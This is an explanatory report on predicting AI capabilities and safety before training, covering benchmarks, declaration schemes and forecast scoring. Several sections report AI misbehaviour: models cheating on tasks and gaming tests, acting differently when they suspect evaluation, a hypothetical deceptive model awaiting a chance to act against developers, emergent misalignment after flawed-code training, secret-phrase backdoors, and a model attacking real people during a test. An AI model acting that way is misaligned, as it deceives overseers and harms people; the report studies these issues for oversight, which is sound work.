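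People at DeepMind have also explained the jump in different ways. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI systems helping to improve their successors were a major factor in the Gemini 4 models. Both explanations could be partly right, but they lead to different forecasts. If the jump came from more computing power, a reviewer could have anticipated it from the size of the planned run. If AI systems are speeding up research, forecasts based on old trends will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

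### Benchmarks and real work

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not show how useful or dangerous a model is in practice. Epoch AI tested practical usefulness by giving models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results against the standard they expect of colleagues. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each.

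A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a wider gap between newer versions of these models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and choose their own output over better work by people, habits that few benchmarks would reveal.

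Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between benchmark results and performance at real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. This is a particular problem for pre-run declarations, because a developer could train a model for the test until it reached the predicted score.

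The 17-point difference should be treated with some caution, because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organization. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which also tested professional work, gave a different ranking. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although that model was weak at software engineering. Both rankings can be correct, since a model's rank may depend on the kind of work tested.

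Overall scores hide such differences even within benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The index is also not perfectly stable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, which is two points above Lee's figure, a difference as large as the gap between the two models' overall scores in Lee's comparison.

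### From most to least predictable

The studies measure error in different ways, so any ranking of what developers can predict depends partly on judgment. The table leaves out harmful behaviour, which depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Dangerous skills can fall in any of the last five rows, but one that no earlier model had belongs in the last row.

| Rank | Quantity | Can anyone predict it before training? | What most often spoils the forecast |
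| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Training loss | Yes, if the developer has tested the same recipe on smaller models | New data or training methods |
| 2 | A pretrained model's average score on many simple tasks | Fairly well, from the predicted loss | Post-training |
| 3 | The best score in the whole field on a broad index | Fairly well, some months ahead | A change in the pace of progress |
| 4 | One model's score on a test that smaller models partly pass | Sometimes, because many tasks have irregular trends | A trend that bends or reverses |
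| 5 | Gains from reinforcement learning | Seldom, though forecasts improve once the run is under way | Early results that fit several curves |
| 6 | Success at long tasks with tools | Only roughly, with errors of up to 20 points in the 2026 forecasts | Differences in elicitation |
| 7 | Quality of real work | No established method exists | Skills and habits that benchmarks do not measure |
| 8 | An ability that every smaller model lacks | No | No earlier results to extend |

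## Can safety be predicted before training?

A pre-run safety declaration would have to cover three questions. Will the model have a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a power company's network? How often will it misbehave in ordinary use, for example by lying to a user about work it has not done? Will it behave well in situations that nobody can test, such as a real opportunity to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control?

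Testers can measure a capability soon after training, and a developer can count cases of misbehaviour after release. But nobody can give a model a real opportunity to escape without risking an actual escape, so a forecast of what the model would do may stay unchecked until such an opportunity arises.

### Will a dangerous capability appear?

Developers have no trend to extend for a dangerous ability that every smaller model lacks, so their safety plans use precursors, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A developer works out how future models could cause harm, decides which easier skills would come first, and tests its current models for them. If a model shows one of these skills, the developer stops until it has taken enough precautions.

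Suppose again that a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. This time the task is a network attack, and testers use a 10-step exercise as the precursor. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the exercise 35 percent of the time and the full attack about 0.003 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will complete the exercise 90 percent of the time and the attack 37 percent of the time. A score of 35 percent on the exercise is therefore a useful warning, unless the next training run takes the model straight from 90 to 99 percent per step.

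Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, want developers to declare assumptions like this one and justify them. They list seven that lie behind forecasts about future models:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The developer has considered every way the next model could cause harm | The model finds a method that no human thought of |
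| The tests measure the precursor skills | A model fails the test but can do the real task in another way |
| The dangerous capability requires the precursors | The capability appears without them |
| Testers bring out the model's full precursor skills | The testers use poor tools, or the model underperforms on purpose |
| The dangerous capability needs much more computing power than the precursors | Both appear in the same run |
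| The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable | Better data or a new training method goes uncounted |
| The resulting forecasts are accurate | Forecasters have no track record, or a new method breaks the trend |

Under this proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and justifications, except where publication would be dangerous, and outside experts would review them. Development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. P5's cost subcommittee also had to note the main assumptions behind each project, but it had no power to stop a project.

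A strict version of this rule would probably halt frontier training today. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could track what makes their models more capable, but that nobody can yet show rigorously that precursor skills must appear before dangerous ones, or that the gap in computing power between them is large enough. They rely on argument and do not measure how often the assumptions fail. Even without a halt, declaring an assumption would be useful. If a developer assumes that the dangerous skill needs ten times the computing power of its precursor, a reviewer can ask for a new round of tests each time computing power doubles.

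### How often will the model misbehave in ordinary use?

OpenAI has tested a way to forecast, shortly before a model's release, how often it will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted how often the new replies broke the rules. After release, the same grader counted violations in real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

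For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across several releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the changes in rate that were at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's older method tests models on prompts that have caused trouble before. In the categories both methods covered, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the older method 54 percent.

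The forecasts of exact rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools worked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

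The researchers had also expected the simulation to beat a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but on average it did no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but less accurate for those whose rates barely changed. The simulation also needs a finished model, so a developer making a declaration before training could use only the simpler forecast, which would miss every large change.

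Average rates are also a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in every 10 million requests. A test of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding this failure, but 10 million real requests have a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks from smaller tests. A model that nearly always refuses a request still has some small probability of complying, and testers can measure that probability even if they never see a harmful answer. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, ranked requests by this probability and looked at the riskiest ones. They found that the risk grows with the number of requests in a regular way:

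−ln p = c/nᵏ

Here p is the probability that the riskiest of n requests produces a harmful answer, and c and k are constants that testers estimate from the ten riskiest requests in their sample. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then produce a harmful answer about 0.2 percent of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

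The team tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts of the risk from 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. That is a wide margin, but a test that finds no failures gives a regulator no estimate at all. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, were less common than overestimates. The method underestimated the risk from the riskiest request 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a standard statistical method.

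Companies handle billions of requests, far more than Jones and colleagues could simulate in their experiments. The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers change their approach when one fails. Finally, the method needs the trained model, so before a run a developer could apply it only to earlier models.

### What the training data can reveal

Small amounts of training can change a model's behaviour in ways that experts do not expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model's answers on unrelated subjects then included harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the team changed the training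 requests to ask for flawed code for a computer-security class. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated this one highly surprising.

Training data can also change a model's preferences without mentioning their subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such changes before training. They ran the training examples through the untrained model, averaged its internal activity, and added that average to its activity while it answered test questions. The hope was that the model would then answer as if it had already learned from the data. For a model called Qwen3-14B, they compared how often it named each of these as its favourite:

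| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third is in the right direction but far too small, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result as the prediction. A developer making a real forecast would not know which strength to choose. Still, neither searching the data for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to read it detected any of these changes.

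The largest test so far, by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Forecasting*, covers more serious failures. They trained 17 models on 32 small datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Their forecaster estimated the probability that a given dataset would make a given model noticeably worse in a given way. They built it using the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five most capable ones, with datasets not used to build it, which resembles the position of a developer about to train its best model yet.

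The forecaster combined four pieces of information in a simple statistical formula:

- how often this kind of failure had appeared in earlier training
- how consistently the dataset encouraged it
- how broadly the dataset encouraged bad behaviour of any kind
- how often the model already behaved this way before training

Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, the forecaster assigned the higher probability to the one where it appeared 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Frontier models that read a sample of the data and made their own forecasts scored between 48 and 65 percent.

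The improvement in the stated probabilities was smaller. Failures appeared in about 22 percent of the test cases, so always answering "22 percent" would give an average squared error of about 0.172. The forecaster's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower.

The same study casts some doubt on using small models to predict the behaviour of large ones. Chen and colleagues showed language models how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data, but the language models' forecasts were still worse than the four-part formula's. A statistical method might get more out of such results. Still, small trial runs have not yet proved as useful for predicting behaviour as they are for predicting training loss.

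These results come from short training runs on 1,000 examples, tested with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed suspicious examples from real training data, the models did better on those questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was too small to be certain. Reinforcement learning would be harder to forecast this way because the model learns from its own attempts, which do not exist until training begins.

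### Can anyone predict behaviour that nobody can test?

In 2023 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed forbidding powerful models whose developers could not predict their outputs. A government would supply several hundred prompts, and the developer would have to predict, without running the model, how likely it was to produce each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose a prompt is "The nurse opened the", and the model gives "door" a probability of 40 percent. A developer who predicted 20 percent would have an error of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities. The developer would pass if its average error stayed below a fixed limit.

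Turner thought that nobody could make such precise predictions without understanding how the model worked, so companies would have a commercial reason to study their models and build more predictable ones. Even a toy model with 6.3 million parameters, Turner thought, was probably too hard to predict without a serious research effort. The likely result was that no company could train a new frontier model for a long time, which Turner welcomed. The test applies to a model that already exists, but Turner suggested repeating it during training so that a developer could not build a dangerous model before anyone checked.

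Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that success on cases people can test may not carry over to the cases that matter. A model might behave badly only when it sees a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Hubinger also described a deceptive model that imitates ordinary text while it waits for a good opportunity to act against its developers. Someone unaware of its plans could predict that it would continue text in the usual way, and those predictions would succeed on every test but fail when the model saw its opportunity.

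Turner replied that ordinary training was unlikely to produce a model that waited for such an exotic signal. Knowing what usually follows in a text would help a developer somewhat, but predicting the exact probabilities would probably require knowledge of the model's internal workings. Developers would also work up from weaker models, so they would not meet a superhuman deceiver first. Turner suggested a harder version in which developers would predict the effects of disabling part of the network, because knowledge of ordinary text would be little help there.

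But Turner accepted that passing the test would not prove a model safe, and came to see it as one test among several. Another reader pointed out that a developer could cheat by training a model to act simply unless a prompt contained a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only during tests. In 2024 Turner withdrew support for the proposal, doubting that pretraining produces deceptive models at all. This reason is separate from Hubinger's objection and does not answer it.

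Hubinger was right that good predictions on ordinary prompts cannot guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Failed predictions are more informative, because a developer who cannot predict what a model does in a laboratory has little basis for confidence about what it will do with real power. Regulators could therefore use failed predictions to reject a developer's claim to understand its model, even if they could not use successful ones to certify safety.

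Hubinger also explained why bad intentions may be harder to detect than dangerous skills. If a model hides a skill, developers can train it on that skill, which will strengthen whatever raises its score. A model that only pretends to be well behaved already gets a good score, so the same kind of training has nothing to correct.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, so a good test result can seem to confirm a wrong safety forecast. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings very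 tentative.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that the problem is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 percent. Anthropic did not estimate whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

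In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

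A mistaken belief about being in a test can also be dangerous. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In their simulations, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A forecaster relying on those answers would have expected better behaviour.

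### How physicists bounded a danger they could not test

Before the Large Hadron Collider started, some people feared that its collisions could create microscopic black holes or strange forms of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists could not safely test this by switching on the machine. In 2008 five physicists reviewed the danger for CERN, and their main evidence came from cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike the Earth from space.

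When a cosmic ray of energy E hits a proton at rest, the energy available to make new particles is √(2mE), where m is the proton's rest energy, about 0.94 GeV. To match the LHC's planned 14 TeV, E must be about 10¹⁷ electron volts. Roughly 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions over the collider's lifetime, so the Earth had already survived the equivalent of more than 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

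The comparison had one important weakness. A new particle made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the Earth, whereas protons at the LHC collide head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano largely addressed this weakness by studying white dwarfs, burnt-out stars so dense that they would stop even the fast particles. If cosmic rays could make black holes capable of destroying the Earth within a few billion years, those black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

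Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that any such assessment is only as sure as its reasoning. An argument may imply a tiny probability of disaster, but the argument itself may contain a mistake in its theory, its model of the situation or its calculations. The total probability is therefore

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

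Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the risk is one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million, so the true risk is about 1,000 times the original estimate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test relied on a flawed calculation of this kind. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

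A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, so this does not show that the LHC was dangerous. Several independent arguments are also much harder to overturn than one. The cosmic-ray evidence was separate from the theoretical prediction that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If two arguments each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

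Doubt about the argument would matter far more for AI. Suppose a developer calculates a one in 10,000 chance that its next model will cause a disaster, but reviewers see a 20 percent chance that one of the declared assumptions is false, in which case the risk would be one in 50. The total risk is then about one in 245. Refining the developer's figure would hardly change this total, so reviewers should spend most of their time on the assumptions.

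### What could play the part of cosmic rays for AI?

The record of earlier models is the most obvious evidence to use, but those models are less capable than the one a frontier developer is about to train. If an earlier model has handled a billion conversations without causing a disaster, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that that model's disaster rate is below three per billion conversations, as long as future conversations are like past ones. The cosmic-ray argument is convincing because many cosmic rays have more energy than the LHC's protons, and a record of lower-energy collisions would have been much less reassuring.

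A company behind the frontier has a better argument if it plans to train a model weaker than several already in public use, because it can point out that the world has survived those models. This is fairly good evidence about capabilities, but not about behaviour, because two models with similar abilities, unlike two protons, can act very differently. On a benchmark that peralice helped to build, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although the same company trained both.

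Developers could instead look for limits that hold no matter how the model turns out. The cosmic-ray argument did not require physicists to know what the collisions would produce. Similarly, a developer could train and test a model on computers with no connection to the outside world, and argue that it could do little harm there however it behaved. Reviewers could inspect this setup before the run, when the model does not yet exist.

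That argument also depends on its assumptions, including that the isolation works and that nobody inside helps the model or steals it. The UK incident is a warning, because a model given a task in a test was still able to attempt an attack on people outside it. Isolation could cover only training and testing. Once a company releases the model to do useful work, it has to give the model some way to affect the world, and the limit no longer holds.

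## What would a developer declare, and how would it be scored?

Developers can forecast some properties of a model much better than others, so a useful declaration would have to state the developer's confidence in each prediction. AI researchers have little practice at making such predictions. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that they describe a model's behaviour in great detail after training but rarely commit to predictions beforehand. This may be starting to change for tests of finished models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting test results, asks testers to register expected performance before running a test.

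### The Training Authorization Application

*Certified Safe* contains the fullest design for a pre-run declaration, which it calls a Training Authorization Application. A company would first tell a new federal regulator how much computing power it planned to use, counting both pretraining and later training. Runs above 10²⁶ operations would need authorization. The regulator could also call in a smaller run if the model had an unusual design or unusually high projected capabilities. A board of officials and independent machine learning experts would then review an application with five parts:

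| Part | What the developer would supply |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | The model's design, its training data and how the company plans to release it |
| Training timeline | The number of operations for each stage of training |
| Checkpoint capability estimates | Predicted performance at several points during training, with tolerance ranges and supporting evidence |
| Safety measures | Frequent tests during training, and safeguards strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than expected |
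| Site certification and security | Data centers secure enough to resist the thieves that such a model would attract |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, which testers can examine while training continues. A developer might predict, for example, that the checkpoint saved halfway through training will score 40 percent on a benchmark, with a tolerance range of 35 to 45 percent. The board would probably reject an application if it could not verify the reasoning behind the estimates. It could accept wide ranges for a very novel model, but the developer would have to narrow them as training went on.

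If a checkpoint scored outside its range, the developer would have to revise its later estimates. *Certified Safe* does not require an explanation, because the cause may be unknown. The developer could regain the board's confidence by getting its next predictions right. If the new estimates were much higher than the old ones, the developer would have to strengthen its security. The board could also pause training in extreme cases, such as when a model matched the best in the world only a third of the way through training.

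*Certified Safe* argues that this arrangement rewards accuracy, because a developer that overestimates its model's capabilities pays for security it does not need, and one that underestimates them risks a pause and closer scrutiny. But the two penalties would have to be roughly balanced. Suppose strong security costs $100 million, a pause costs another $50 million, and the developer sees a 60 percent chance that its model will need the security. If it predicts a capable model, it pays $100 million. If it predicts a weak one, it has a 60 percent chance of paying $150 million and otherwise pays nothing, so understating would save it $10 million on average.

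The design also has no score. It checks only whether a result falls inside the tolerance range, so a developer gets no credit for a narrow range and no extra penalty for a large miss, unless the board decides to act.

A government could introduce such a system in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring developers to give notice of planned runs. Later, a developer would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, including the capabilities it expected. Eventually, some runs might need approval in advance.

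### Predicting test results without running the tests

Chan's prediction evaluations do produce a score, though for models that already exist. In Chan's main example, a developer has asked a regulator for permission to release a model and has submitted its own test results. The procedure has six steps:

1. The regulator builds a new set of tests, similar in kind to the developer's but more varied.
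2. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored environment where they cannot run those tests on the model.
3. It describes the tests to them in detail.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed.
5. The developer answers yes or no.
6. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the answers.

Chan would treat accuracy close to 50 percent as evidence of poor understanding. That standard is too easy when most of the answers are the same. If the model fails 90 percent of the tests, anyone can score 90 percent by always predicting failure. It would be better to follow Chan's other suggestion and compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. If the developer did poorly, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block release or further training until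 the developer's predictions improved.

The developer has an incentive to run the tests first and report the results as predictions. Besides the monitored room, Chan suggests describing the tests only in general terms, describing only some of them, or limiting the time and computing power available for the prediction. The limits must not be so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model's results.

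A developer can't test a model before training it, but it could quietly train a near-copy and test that, or find out what the tests contain and train the model for them. To prevent the second, a regulator could publish only a description of the tests and a few sample questions, keeping the rest secret until training ended. To address near-copies, it could require developers to list their trial runs, much as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls for researchers to disclose how many versions of an experiment they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Developers can legitimately base a forecast on trial runs, but a forecast based on runs a thousandth of the final size shows more understanding than one based on a run half the size.

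Chan is not sure that scoring predictions is worth the trouble. A developer that doubts its test results could run more tests instead. And if every developer is equally bad at predicting, the scores will not help a regulator tell them apart. The first objection is weak before training, when there is no model to test.

### What counts as one run?

A trigger of 10²⁶ operations would now miss most new Claude models, going by Kaplan's data. Developers use more than computing power to decide which of their own runs need a full safety assessment. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, some set a minimum amount of computing but make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. They also consider whether the model will be a major launch, whether its design is significantly better and what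 kinds of input it will handle. They usually skip the assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier.

A regulator could copy this by combining a much lower computing threshold with the developer's own expectations. A company could then avoid the rule by expecting too little of its models. To prevent that, the regulator could treat any undeclared model that performs near the frontier in tests as a failed forecast.

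Developers also keep training models after release. A rule might require a new declaration whenever further training had added 10 percent to the computing power used to train the model. The increase would have to be measured from the last declaration, not the last version, because otherwise ten rounds that each added 9 percent would multiply the total by about 2.4 without requiring a new declaration. The Department of Energy adds up a project's cost increases for the same reason.

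Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, explain that most current models stay fixed because learning new tasks tends to damage old skills. Some future models may keep learning as people use them and so never have a final version. For these models, a declaration could cover a period, such as the next three months, instead of a training run.

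A fixed model can also become more capable without any further training. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish three sources of such gains:

- **More computing power per answer.** If a model solves a problem on 10 percent of attempts, it will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts 88 percent of the time. That is enough if the user can recognise a right answer. With a method that combines many attempts, a small open model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini.
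- **Better tools and software around the model.** A Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's coding agent in autumn 2025.
- **Restricted assets.** A government could give a model classified data on software flaws that the developer's testers have never seen.

Legal thresholds based on training compute don't account for any of this. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute per answer.

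A forecast such as "the model will solve 60 percent of these problems" is incomplete unless it specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. For dangerous abilities, Goemans and colleagues favour asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. A declaration might specify five skilled programmers with $1 million of computing and three months. The developer still could not anticipate every tool that outsiders will build, so Goemans and colleagues want governments to oversee companies, cloud providers and finished products as well as models.

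### A sample declaration

The declaration below and its results are invented. A company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations and will stop when it has used them. The benchmark is a secret set of 100 computer-security problems. An outside team will give the model one attempt at each, with standard tools and a fixed computing budget. The model reaches the danger threshold if it carries out a complete attack on a simulated company network without human help.

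| Claim | Forecast | Result | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model will solve at least 60 percent of the benchmark | 80 percent chance | It solved 74 percent | 0.04 (Brier) |
| The model's benchmark score, in percent | 90 percent range of 50 to 70 | 74 | 100 (interval) |
| The model will cross the danger threshold | 5 percent chance | It crossed it | 0.90 (Brier) |
| No new kind of misbehaviour will appear in more than 3 of every 100,000 replies | 90 percent chance | Auditors found none | 0.01 (Brier) |

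The last claim is meant to cover problems that nobody thought to list. Williams and colleagues registered a similar one for GPT-5.4, with a limit of about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. They planned to examine roughly 700,000 replies, in which a misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and at least 10 times with more than 99 percent probability. They assumed that their auditors would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared 10 times. The claim depends mostly on that assumption, which could fail because a model can misbehave in ways that an auditor does not recognise as misbehaviour.

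### How the scores work

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, applies to yes-or-no claims:

penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. The company gave an 80 percent chance to something that happened, so its penalty is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. It gave a 5 percent chance to the danger threshold event, which also happened, so its penalty there is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90.

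The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the company believes the chance is 80 percent and says so, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If it exaggerates to 100 percent or hedges at 60 percent, the expected penalty rises to 0.20. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews many other rules with this property.

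The Brier score barely separates low forecasts of a rare danger that then happens. A company that gave the attack a 0.1 percent chance would have received a penalty of 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.90 for a 5 percent forecast, although its probability was 50 times lower. The logarithmic score, −ln p for an event that happens, separates the two forecasts clearly, with penalties of 6.9 for 0.1 percent and 3.0 for 5 percent. If the forecast was zero, the penalty is infinite. The organisers of an American flu forecasting contest therefore capped the penalty at 10, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) notes that the cap stops the rule from being proper. A regulator could instead reject forecasts of exactly zero.

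Ranges need a different formula, the interval score:

penalty = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

The ends of the range are l and u, and α is the probability the forecaster assigns to results outside it. For a 90 percent range α is 0.1, so each point by which the result falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. The company's range of 50 to 70 is 20 points wide and missed the result by 4, which gives 20 + 20 × 4, or 100. A more cautious company stating 30 to 90 would have scored 60, all of it from the width. If the model had scored 65 percent, the narrow range would have had the better score, 20 against 60.

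This score is proper too. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds 1 to the penalty, but it removes 20 if the result lies above the new top. A developer therefore expects to gain by raising the top until the chance of a result above it falls to 5 percent, which is where the top of an honest 90 percent range should be.

A regulator should not simply average all the penalties, because interval scores are in benchmark points and Brier scores are not. Averages also hide serious misses. If the company had made 19 other yes-or-no claims with a penalty of 0.04 each, adding the danger-threshold claim would raise its average only to 0.08, which looks excellent. Dangerous capabilities therefore need a separate score. The regulator also has to choose the scoring rule in advance, since different proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

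### Proving when the forecast was made

A score is worthless if the developer can change the forecast after seeing the result. In *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well language models comply with rules, the researchers wrote their predictions into their analysis code before the relevant runs. They call these "stated predictions" rather than a registration because no third party could verify that the text had stayed the same.

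OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts show why outsiders need to see every version of a forecast. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts with an independent archive on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and improved ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected errors in the figures for the rival methods, including one that had made their own method look better. The table shows how the comparison with OpenAI's older testing method changed. The last column gives the probability of seeing a lead at least that large if the two methods were equally good.

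| Version | Timing | Probability of such a lead by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First forecasts | Before release | 13 percent |
| Improved forecasts | After release, before the team saw the results | 0.6 percent |
| Corrected analysis | After the team saw the results | 4.7 percent |

The forecasts that OpenAI made before release were therefore the least convincing. Outsiders know this only because the team published all three versions.

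The Frontier Model Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in a test only once they start using it, so strict registration can lock in a bad test. A compromise, suggested by the Department of Energy's practice, is to let developers amend a declaration but to keep the original and score both versions.

### How much a few runs can reveal

Even a perfectly calibrated developer will sometimes look overconfident. If it makes ten independent claims at 90 percent confidence, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten come true, a 39 percent chance that exactly one fails, and a 26 percent chance that two or more fail.

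Ten claims are too few to reliably tell an overconfident developer from a well-calibrated one. Suppose a regulator penalises any developer that misses two or more of ten claims made with 90 percent confidence. A developer whose claims come true 90 percent of the time would be penalised about a quarter of the time, while one whose claims come true only 70 percent of the time would escape a penalty about 15 percent of the time. With 100 independent claims, the first should miss about 10 and the second about 30, so a limit of 20 misses would misjudge either of them less than 2 percent of the time.

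Forecasts about the same model are not independent, however. If a new training method works better than expected, the model may exceed its forecasts in coding, chemistry and hacking together, and ten misses would then reflect one mistake. A developer with two or three major runs a year might therefore need many years to build a record long enough to judge its forecasting. Forecasts for checkpoints and smaller models would add to the record faster.

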